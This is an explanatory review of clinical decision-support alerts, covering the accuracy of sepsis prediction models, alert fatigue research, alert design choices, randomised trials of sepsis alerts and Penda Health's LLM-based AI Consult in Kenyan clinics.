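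The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could flag patients whom doctors were already treating. When a later evaluation excluded scores calculated after treatment began, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

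| Health system | AUROC | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | PPV per visit | PPV per score (sepsis within 4 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 2% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 2% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 4% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 2% |

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, whose PPV per visit was only 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. But even in Oregon, about three in four flagged patients did not develop sepsis. The table also shows the effect of prevalence. The model was best at distinguishing patients who developed sepsis from those who did not at MetroHealth, yet its PPV was higher in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

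A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. The 60% leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, whom the researchers excluded on Epic's advice. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there to about 42%.

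The last column is low partly because it counts every score above the threshold, and the model produces a score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap in an untuned version 2 running in shadow mode at three Boston-area hospitals. When they measured per score instead of per hospitalisation, PPV fell from 14.5% to 4% and AUROC from 0.86 to 0.62. They argue that counting by patient overstates a model's performance. For patients with sepsis, the usual method takes the highest score shortly before onset and discards earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis mostly go home within hours, which gives the model little time to raise a false alarm.

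In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) studied a model at Mass General Brigham, another Boston health system. A threshold low enough to catch 82% of sepsis cases flagged 21% of all visits, and 11% of the flagged visits were sepsis cases (a PPV of 11%). No threshold brought the PPV above 50%. When the researchers weighed missed cases against false alarms, they found the model beneficial only if false alarms did little harm. Under two other official definitions of sepsis, the PPV was 7% and 6%, so whether an alert counts as false depends partly on which definition the hospital uses.

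### Quiet periods

The simplest way to reduce alerts is a quiet period, during which the system can't raise another alert about the same patient. A child who stayed above P-WIN's threshold for a whole day could trigger 48 alerts, one for each half-hourly score, but only two with the 12-hour quiet period the researchers used.

A quiet period after an alert removes repeats, but it doesn't make the first alert more likely to be correct. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour quiet period for version 2 of Epic's model and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, while PPV stayed low.

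A quiet period after an alert can also suppress a useful one. In the Boston-area data that Tuttle and colleagues examined, 13.6% of scores crossed the threshold in the first two hours, compared with at most 2.9% later. Because 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, an early false alarm could silence the system just as the patient became ill. With an eight-hour quiet period, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. This drop probably overstates the harm, because a nurse who saw the first alert may still be watching the patient.

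The length of the quiet period can also depend on the response to the alert. COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California San Diego, alerts nurses in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model sends no further alerts for eight hours if the nurse replies "no infection suspected", and for 12 hours if the nurse replies that they will notify a doctor or that treatment is under way. It can therefore alert again sooner when nobody is acting on the first alert.

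### A model that abstains

COMPOSER can also decline to give a score. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how it uses conformal prediction to recognise patients unlike those it was trained on. The model first condenses a patient's test results, vital signs and other data into a short list of numbers. It then compares this list with two stored collections, one from past patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the new patient doesn't resemble either closely enough, the model returns "indeterminate" and raises no alert. Otherwise, it calculates a risk score. A patient can look unfamiliar because data are missing or mistyped, or because the hospital works differently from the one where the model was trained.

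COMPOSER abstained on roughly 20% of scoring windows for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. At a hospital that had not supplied training data, it produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network, a reduction of 85%. In the emergency department, the reduction was 78%. These reductions can't be attributed to abstention alone, because COMPOSER also handled missing data differently from the simpler network.

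PPV rose only from 23.0% to 24.3% in intensive care. If false alarms fell by 85% and the model kept its true alarms, PPV should have risen to about 67%. Presumably the paper uses different units for the false-alarm reduction and PPV, or the model also lost many repeated true alarms.

When the system abstains, clinicians may take its silence to mean that the patient is at low risk, which can lead to errors of omission. The researchers acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case. They suggest that the system could recommend an action, such as ordering the missing blood tests.

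Boussina and colleagues studied the sepsis model COMPOSER in live use from December 2022 to April 2023. It produced 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and nurses said they would notify a doctor in over half of cases. Among patients with sepsis, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without the alerts. Actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so much of this gap comes from the prediction. The improvement was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the study did not examine patients without sepsis, whom false alarms can harm.

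### A language model that reads the notes

Conformal prediction deals with unfamiliar patients, but many false alarms come from familiar patients with middling scores. The UCSD team's next version, COMPOSER-LLM, looks for further evidence in these patients' notes. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, describe how it works:

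1. COMPOSER gives a risk score from 0 to 1 every hour. Above 0.75, the system raises an alert immediately, and below 0.5 it does nothing.
2. For scores in between, an LLM searches the doctors' notes and scan reports for about 50 signs and symptoms, such as fever or confusion. It answers each question three times, and the system takes the majority answer.
3. A separate calculator uses these answers to rank 19 conditions by likelihood, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it, such as heart failure.
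4. The system raises an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the LLM has found a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes.

On past records, PPV rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity hardly changed (72.9% to 72.1%). In a 20-bed department, false alarms would fall from about 18 a day to four. A six-week run in shadow mode gave similar results. The LLM was Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, so a current one might do better.

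These figures are probably too favourable. The researchers included only patients whose score had passed 0.5 at least once, which inflates sensitivity by leaving out sepsis cases that COMPOSER never scored above 0.5. This doesn't affect PPV, since only the included patients could trigger an alert, but the scoring rule does inflate it. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as true if severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five, while an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if severe sepsis came first. A nurse would therefore receive some false alarms that the study did not count. However, two doctors on the research team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so many of the alerts may still have been useful.

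The system then went live in the same two emergency departments. A 2026 conference abstract, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance*, compares COMPOSER's alerts from December 2022 to July 2024 with COMPOSER-LLM's from August 2024 to March 2025. The share of alerts to which clinicians replied "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. Median time to antibiotics went from 140 to 112 minutes, but the change was not statistically significant.

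A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the LLM caused the fall in these replies, because staff, training and habits may have changed over more than two years and no department kept the old system as a control. The analysis adjusted for season, patients' other illnesses and the number of patients, but it could not adjust for unrecorded changes.

The reply is also a weak proxy for accuracy, because it records what a clinician thought at the time, not whether the patient had sepsis. Clinicians might dismiss fewer alerts because the alerts are better or because they trust the new system more. Part of the fall may also come from the system's design. For middling scores, COMPOSER-LLM alerts only when the notes already suggest a bacterial infection, so clinicians have less reason to reply that they don't suspect one. Some of these alerts may add little to what the doctor has already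 written. The replies also miss any alert the LLM wrongly suppresses, because clinicians never see it.

A lower share of dismissals doesn't necessarily mean fewer interruptions either. The abstract lists 2,539 alerts over 20 months with the old system (about 127 a month) and 1,978 over eight months with the new one (about 247 a month). If those counts are complete, "no infection suspected" replies rose from about 35 to about 50 a month. The counts may be incomplete, though, because Boussina and colleagues counted 235 alerts a month in the old system's first five months.

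## Alert fatigue and the form of the alert

A nurse can dismiss a false alert in a few seconds, but it may also make her less attentive to later alerts, including useful ones. Hospitals often blame this effect, called alert fatigue, when clinicians override alerts (dismiss them without doing what they recommend), but researchers disagree about its causes and rarely measure it directly.

### Overload and desensitisation

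Researchers have proposed two mechanisms for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which a clinician has so much work and information to get through that she can't sort the useful alerts from the rest. The other is desensitisation, in which she has seen an alert so often that she no longer reacts to it, even on a quiet day. A hospital needs to know which it is dealing with, because removing useless alerts should relieve overload, while changing the look of an old alert should help only against desensitisation.

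Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for both in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as overdue vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

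The researchers tested for overload by comparing clinicians with one another. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit, and 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference.

The 30% is a relative fall, for example from 20% to 14%. At those rates, a clinician who receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% acts on 0.6 of them, and one who receives four and accepts 14% acts on 0.56. Clinicians with more reminders were therefore acting on about as many as their colleagues, as one would expect if each visit leaves time for only so much extra work. However, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit the overload explanation.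 The researchers suspect that an unmeasured difference between the patients was the cause.

The finding on repeats may also have a simpler explanation. Clinicians overrode repeated reminders 88% of the time if they had overridden the first one, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. They may just be making the same decision again about the same patient. If so, a clinician with many repeats would have a low acceptance rate even if she read every new alert carefully.

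The lack of a link with patient numbers also doesn't show that busy clinicians respond to alerts as well as others do. Annual patient totals mostly reflect whether clinicians work full-time or part-time, and the researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

To test for desensitisation, Ancker's team followed six reminders introduced during the study. If clinicians were getting used to them, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. This happened with only one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, probably because more patients had already got the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. But six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped reacting to reminders in general before the new ones appeared.

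Other evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) found no such decline over five years for an alert about painkillers that some patients break down slowly for genetic reasons. Clinicians accepted 60% of these alerts in 2020, 66% in 2022 and 60% in 2024. There were only 2,361 alerts in all, so perhaps clinicians keep responding to an alert if it stays rare.

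### What an override rate can show

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a working definition of alert fatigue and found only one. It used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue, which measures a possible cause rather than any change in clinicians. Ten of the reviews reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

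A high override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the overrides were appropriate. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so an 80% override rate could reflect almost perfect judgement or very poor judgement. Only five of the 44 studies in the review examined patient outcomes.

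Many overrides are correct because the alert is wrong. If 14% of sepsis alerts are true, as in the invented example in the previous section, a nurse with perfect judgement would override 86% of them. An alert can also be accurate but reach someone who can't use it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert prompting doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines. It appears if a doctor opens the task before the pharmacist has finished their part, and the sensible response is to close it.

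A patient's history can make a warning less relevant. In the painkiller study, clinicians accepted 40% of alerts about patients who had taken this type of drug before, and the paper's counts imply that they accepted 96% of alerts about other patients. These clinicians were clearly not dismissing alerts at random, although having tolerated a drug before doesn't prove that it is safe for a patient who breaks it down slowly.

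*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts from a single year, an average of 11 per patient. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. More than half of the alerts concerned opioids, and the most commonly recorded reactions were itching, rash and nausea, which can be side effects rather than allergies. However, clinicians also overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions. Ray and colleagues argue that similar override rates for different types of alert suggest fatigue, because clinicians who read the alerts should treat the serious ones differently. These figures fit that pattern, although some patients may have taken the drug safely since the reaction, which could justify the override.

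Ray's team proposes a better measure, a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses compared with an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has validated it yet, and it would be expensive because experts would have to judge individual responses. Many hospitals also have no baseline from before their clinicians began receiving alerts.

### What junior doctors describe

For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals. The doctors described several experiences as alert fatigue. They sometimes failed to notice an alert, especially a passive one. They recognised others from the title or layout and closed them without reading further. They read some alerts but found them tiring because the meaning was unclear or the response took too many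 steps.

The doctors often did not feel fatigued when they dismissed an alert on sight, because doing so took little effort. Speed is therefore a poor measure of fatigue. A doctor who closes an alert in one second may have recognised it correctly or mistaken it for another. Some of the doctors said that allergy and interaction alerts looked alike. Some had seen colleagues miss doses or prescribe drugs to which the patient was allergic, and blamed these errors on alert fatigue.

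The doctors' accounts support both mechanisms. Some described what sounds like overload, with fatigue coming in waves on busy ward rounds or when several alerts arrived at once on top of pagers, emails and phone calls. Others described becoming complacent, and one said that after an alert had appeared 20 times in a day, people stopped paying attention whatever its colour. As in Ancker's data, repetition and irrelevance bothered the doctors more than the total number of alerts did. The doctors volunteered for the study, so it can't show how common any of these experiences is.

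### Interruptive or passive

Clinicians must deal with an interruptive alert, such as a pop-up, before they can continue working. They can choose when to look at a passive alert, such as an icon beside a patient's name.

A randomised trial, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025), compared pop-ups with passive prompts for the same advice. A statistical model identified patients at high risk of attempting suicide, and the software recommended that clinicians assess them in person. Across 596 encounters, pop-ups led to significantly more assessments. The researchers don't yet know whether the extra assessments prevent suicide attempts, and they call for larger trials that take account of alert burden. The advantage may also depend on pop-ups being rare, in which case a hospital that used them for everything would lose it.

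Interrupting nurses doesn't guarantee their attention either. *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* describes a randomised study of sepsis care in which a disruptive alert offered nurses a short lesson. The alert appeared more than 30,000 times, but nurses opened the lesson only 30 times, and delays to antibiotics did not fall. Nurses in the middle of a task may answer a quick question about a patient, but they are unlikely to stop for a lesson.

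Staff may switch off alerts that interrupt them too often. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, nurses had ignored or disabled alarms.

### Severity tiers

A hospital can sort alerts into tiers and give each tier a different form. The most dangerous drug combinations might block the prescription, moderate ones might produce a pop-up, and minor ones might appear as a note at the side of the screen. The Philadelphia team applied the same logic when it suggested active notifications only for the children at highest risk. The traffic-light alert in Kenyan clinics, described in the next section, is another example.

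The evidence for tiers is limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a narrative review, found that only single-site studies had shown tiers to be feasible. Tiers should help most when each level looks different and the top level stays rare. Colour alone may lose its effect with repetition, as the doctor quoted above found. Newton's interviews suggest that clinicians also infer importance from how easily they can close an alert. One doctor reasoned that a truly critical alert would not have a "not now" button.

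A simpler alternative is to remove the least useful alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Removing those alerts could have lowered the rate even if pharmacists paid no more attention to the rest. Suppose pharmacists override 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always override. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%. They would still have 50 fewer interruptions. To show that attention had improved, the hospital would need to compare how pharmacists responded to the alerts it kept, before and after the change.

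### Timing

Many alerts appear when a clinician opens a patient's record, because software can easily detect that moment, but it is often a bad time for the clinician. One of the Australian doctors described opening a chart with a specific goal, when updating the patient's resuscitation plan is not a priority. Most of the reminders in Ancker's study also appeared when the record was opened, which may have contributed to the low acceptance rate.

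A "remind me later" button gives the clinician some control. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 59.6% of the time and asked for a reminder at the next visit 14.6% of the time (182 postponements). Of these postponements, 18 were from clinicians who had already postponed, so most clinicians did not repeatedly put off the decision.

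Software can also reserve alerts for steps in care that staff might miss. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2024), a hospital tested a system that began monitoring treatment once a clinician had agreed that sepsis was likely. It paged staff only when they were at risk of missing a step, such as giving antibiotics within three hours. Staff completed the recommended steps more often in the weeks when the system was on, but mortality did not change. Because these alerts start only after a clinician has judged sepsis likely, they avoid most false alarms but can't help patients whose sepsis nobody has recognised.

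### Asking for a reason

Some alerts require clinicians to give a reason before overriding them. The extra step is meant to make clinicians think, and it produces a record that the hospital can use to find faulty alerts.

Some of the junior doctors approved of this for important alerts because it made them at least skim the text. Others said nobody had taught them how to respond, so they picked whatever seemed to make sense. In the allergy study, clinicians gave the reason "Interaction noted, will take precautions" for 42.8% of overrides and "Chart Review: No Action" for another 29.1%. O'Sullivan and colleagues concluded that stock reasons such as "Will monitor" gave little insight into fatigue. A clinician can choose one of these without reading the alert, and the hospital can't tell whether she took any precautions.

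Reasons specific to the decision are more informative. In the blood-pressure study, the most common one was a plan to repeat the measurement, which is a sensible response to a single high reading and which the hospital can check. Clinicians also typed 98 comments, in which some disagreed with the recommendation, some said the patient could not tolerate the drug and some thought another doctor should decide. Hospitals can use these comments to improve the alert, but they don't show that writing them led to better decisions. The narrative review found only single-site studies of required reasons, as it did for tiers.

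### Who receives the alert

In one of the reviews in Ray's collection, Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019) examined 39 studies of medication alerts and concluded that hospitals may be able to reduce alert fatigue by changing how clinicians interact with alerts and by tailoring alerts to clinical roles. A hospital might, for example, send certain alerts to pharmacists instead of the prescribing doctor. Pharmacists know more about drug interactions, and checking prescriptions is their main task, so the alerts interrupt them less.

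Clinicians can respond very differently to the same alert. In Ancker's study, nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug warning, after adjustment for differences between their patients, though both groups had low acceptance rates (0.9% and 0.2%). Acceptance of the painkiller alert ranged from 43% among rheumatologists to 96% in emergency care. Differences between patients may explain much of this gap, since rheumatologists often treat people who already take these painkillers, and clinicians overrode most alerts about such patients.

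Alerts sent to a whole team may go unanswered. The junior doctors said they gave these alerts low priority because each member could assume somebody else would act. They were more receptive when the responsibility was clearly their own, as with the medicines a patient takes home.

One randomised trial tested an automatic alert to a specific role, the pharmacist, together with a warning flag in the patient's record. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes the trial, which included 598 emergency patients with sepsis at one hospital. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours for the roughly half of patients whose care included the flag and the alert, compared with 3.0 hours for those under standard care. Because the trial tested the two together, it can't show how much the pharmacist contributed.

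A larger trial, Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, could separate the effect of alerting nurses from that of alerting prescribing clinicians. Researchers randomly assigned 25,668 patients to an alert for the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither. The trial is complete, but its registry entry gives no results.

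### TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins published results in 2022 for a sepsis alert that combined several of these design choices. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) uses machine learning to estimate each patient's risk from the health record. When it raises an alert, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list. Clicking the icon opens a page in the patient's chart that lists the factors behind the alert, the estimated risks of severe sepsis and death, and the status of any sepsis treatment. The page then prompts the clinician to enter whether they think the patient has sepsis. A nurse can look first and pass the alert on if they see signs of a new infection or confusion.

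*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of clinicians' experiences with TREWS, reports that the system screened 469,419 visits at five hospitals and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% they did so within three hours.

The 89% includes every alert that clinicians evaluated, and in most of these they answered that the patient did not have sepsis. They confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or about a third of all alerts. The 89% shouldn't be compared with the 20% of drug-interaction alerts that clinicians accept, because clinicians can evaluate an alert without accepting it.

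The answers suggest that clinicians were using their judgement. They confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who met the researchers' definition of sepsis and, the published counts imply, about 25% of the rest. But nobody recorded what they thought before the alert, so these rates don't show how much TREWS influenced them.

Several things probably contributed to the high response rate. On clinicians' advice, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. This gave less early warning, but clinicians found the alerts more credible. Only about 7% of visits triggered an alert. The team trained staff at each hospital, tried the system with a small group first and sent weekly summaries of how staff were using it. Even so, clinicians were less likely to respond promptly when their unit had received many alerts in the past day, which fits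 the overload explanation. They were more likely to respond if they had recently evaluated another alert, although this may only mean that some clinicians liked the system more than others.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, contrasts TREWS with the Epic Sepsis Model. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes much of the difference to the fact that nurses and doctors helped design TREWS. That may be right, but the two systems also differ in accuracy, setting and institutional support, and acknowledging an alert is a different action from evaluating one.

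### Prompt and late responders

Among patients with sepsis, the median time to an antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or did not respond in time. This comparison is close to circular, because a doctor who believes her patient has sepsis will both confirm the alert and order antibiotics. The gap would exist even if the alert had no influence on her. When the researchers compared prompt evaluations with late or missing ones, regardless of whether the clinician confirmed or dismissed the alert, the gap shrank to 1.12 hours.

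*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours, and treats this as evidence that the alert improved outcomes. This inference has a similar problem, because the researchers did not randomly assign patients to get a prompt response. Suppose some patients have obvious sepsis and others have an illness that is harder to recognise and more dangerous. In the invented example below, a prompt response does not affect anyone's survival.

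| Patients | Risk of death | Prompt response | Late or no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with obvious sepsis | 10% | 80 patients, 8 deaths | 20 patients, 2 deaths |
| 100 with confusing symptoms | 20% | 40 patients, 8 deaths | 60 patients, 12 deaths |
| All 200 | 15% | 120 patients, 16 deaths (13%) | 80 patients, 14 deaths (18%) |

Mortality is about four percentage points lower with a prompt response, purely because clinicians respond faster to the patients who are less likely to die. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the health record, as the TREWS team did in its analysis of antibiotics, but not for everything a doctor notices at the bedside or for how busy the ward was. The bias could also hide a real benefit, if clinicians hurried to the sickest patients instead.

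All of these patients were in hospitals that used TREWS, so the study compares faster and slower responses to the system. To learn whether patients do better with the alert than without it, researchers need a group whose clinicians don't see it.

### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

SCREEN (2025), a trial in five Saudi hospitals, had such a group. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises medical research, describes the trial's design and results. The alert used a simple rule instead of AI. It appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. Every ward began with the alerts running but hidden, and the researchers chose at random when they would become visible on each ward, a design called a stepped-wedge trial.

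On wards where the alerts were visible, nurses acknowledged them for 73% of the patients who triggered them, and doctors for 72%. These patients were about twice as likely to get intravenous fluids within 12 hours as similar patients on wards where the alerts were silent (14.4% compared with 6.8%).

The effect on deaths is less clear. Among about 60,000 patients, 3.2% of those with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of those without them. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts. These results can both be correct because 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of those without, which would be expected to raise the number of deaths. The groups differed because the trial ran during the pandemic and used a stepped-wedge design, in which the visible alerts come later on average.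 But the benefit appears only after adjustment, so it depends on how well the adjustment accounts for the pandemic.

SCREEN also found signs of harm. After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts were more likely to start dialysis and to develop *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can cause. Treating more people for suspected sepsis could plausibly explain the increase in *C. difficile*, although infections with drug-resistant bacteria became less common.

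Trials of machine-learning alerts have had mixed results. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested an alert in four children's emergency departments. The model predicted which children were likely to develop shock, so that doctors could treat them before it began. According to the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, 39.0% of children received early treatment with the alert and 38.9% without it. The alert had no material effect on shock or on time to antibiotics. An early prediction may be hard to act on if the patient does not yet look ill, which is perhaps why the TREWS clinicians preferred to wait for a sign of organ dysfunction.

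A machine-learning alert had more success at a hospital in Thailand, according to the systematic review that described the pharmacist trial. With the alert, 68.4% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, but these patients were already getting them quickly, so there was little delay to remove.

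Pooled results look better than those of most of these trials. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with sepsis alerts. But much of the research on such alerts is not randomised, according to Critical Care Reviews. Hospitals often introduce an alert together with staff training and new treatment rules, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the alert's effect from the effects of those changes.

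### Sepsis alerts in the NHS

*Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the National Health Service (NHS) trusts that run England's acute hospitals. Of 85 trusts with electronic records, 59 had digital sepsis alerts. Most used NEWS2, a score that nurses can also calculate by hand from a patient's vital signs. The researchers found no trust using an algorithm trained on patient data.

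The researchers then studied deaths among 607,980 patients with serious infections in three trusts, one of which used a paper-based screening tool. Mortality was lower in each trust after it introduced its tool. Once the researchers had adjusted for existing trends and changes in the patients, a clear overall effect remained in only one trust, where the odds of death fell by 14% when the digital alert began. Patients with bleeding in the upper gut, whom a sepsis alert should not affect, showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation.

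That trust's alert used blood tests as well as vital signs, which may have made it more accurate. In the other two trusts, only older patients seemed to benefit. One of them appears to have used the paper tool, so some of the benefit may come from screening patients systematically, whether or not a computer raises the alert.

The researchers also interviewed 22 health professionals. All of them liked having the alert inside the patient's record, where they could check it against test results and medical history, and they described it as one "piece of the puzzle". They found it more useful on general wards than in intensive care, where experienced staff already watch patients closely. It also worked better where an emergency team was available day and night and where staff had few other intrusive alerts. At two of the three sites, staff said that heavy workloads delayed their response.

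## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics, from prototype to randomised trial

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, has developed an alert called AI Consult. An LLM reads the clinician's notes during a visit and points out possible mistakes. Researchers studied the prototype and a redesigned version, then ran a randomised trial, so readers can see how particular design decisions changed what clinicians did.

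Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe for patients of every age without a doctor. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda began with fixed rules, adding decision trees for some common conditions to its record system in 2019 and 2020. These and other efforts to improve care raised adherence to national guidelines from about 40% to over 90% within a year. But the decision trees covered few conditions, and clinical officers still made many errors in taking histories and choosing diagnoses.

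### A button that clinicians had to press

In February 2024, Penda added a button to the record. A clinician who wanted help pressed it and chose a type of feedback, and an OpenAI model commented on the notes written so far.

Korom and colleagues reported that clinicians used the button in about 60% of visits. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% over the first eight months, so it presumably reached 60% later. Clinicians preferred a one-paragraph summary (61% of requests) to a longer consultation (15%). Some asked for help only when a case seemed complex or unclear. A clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to press the button. Obong'o's team advised developers to look for alternatives to a tool that runs only on request.

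Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 uses of the button from July to September 2024. In 62% of them, the clinician made no change in response to the advice. In 362 (25%), the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the LLM. Yet in Obong'o's study, 99.5% of clinicians' ratings of the responses were a thumbs up.

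The reviewers also judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained a harmful recommendation, and that clinicians had at least partly adopted 67 of these (58%) in the final notes. The LLM's advice led clinicians to remove or reduce only 22% of the risks the reviewers had found in the original notes. The researchers concluded that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

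This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers re-examined the most serious cases and found that most were omissions, such as AI Consult endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then changed nothing would count as having adopted harmful advice, whereas reducing a risk always required a change.

Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 responses and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards or seen very different cases.

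### An alert that runs by itself

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a system that checks every visit automatically:

1. The clinician finishes typing in a key field (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and clicks elsewhere.
2. The record system sends the notes so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The accompanying prompt summarises Kenyan guidelines and describes what Penda's clinics can offer.
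3. The LLM returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing.
5. She can change her plan or leave it as it is. If she changes it, the system checks the notes again.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood count also showed anaemia. After AI Consult flagged this, the clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses.

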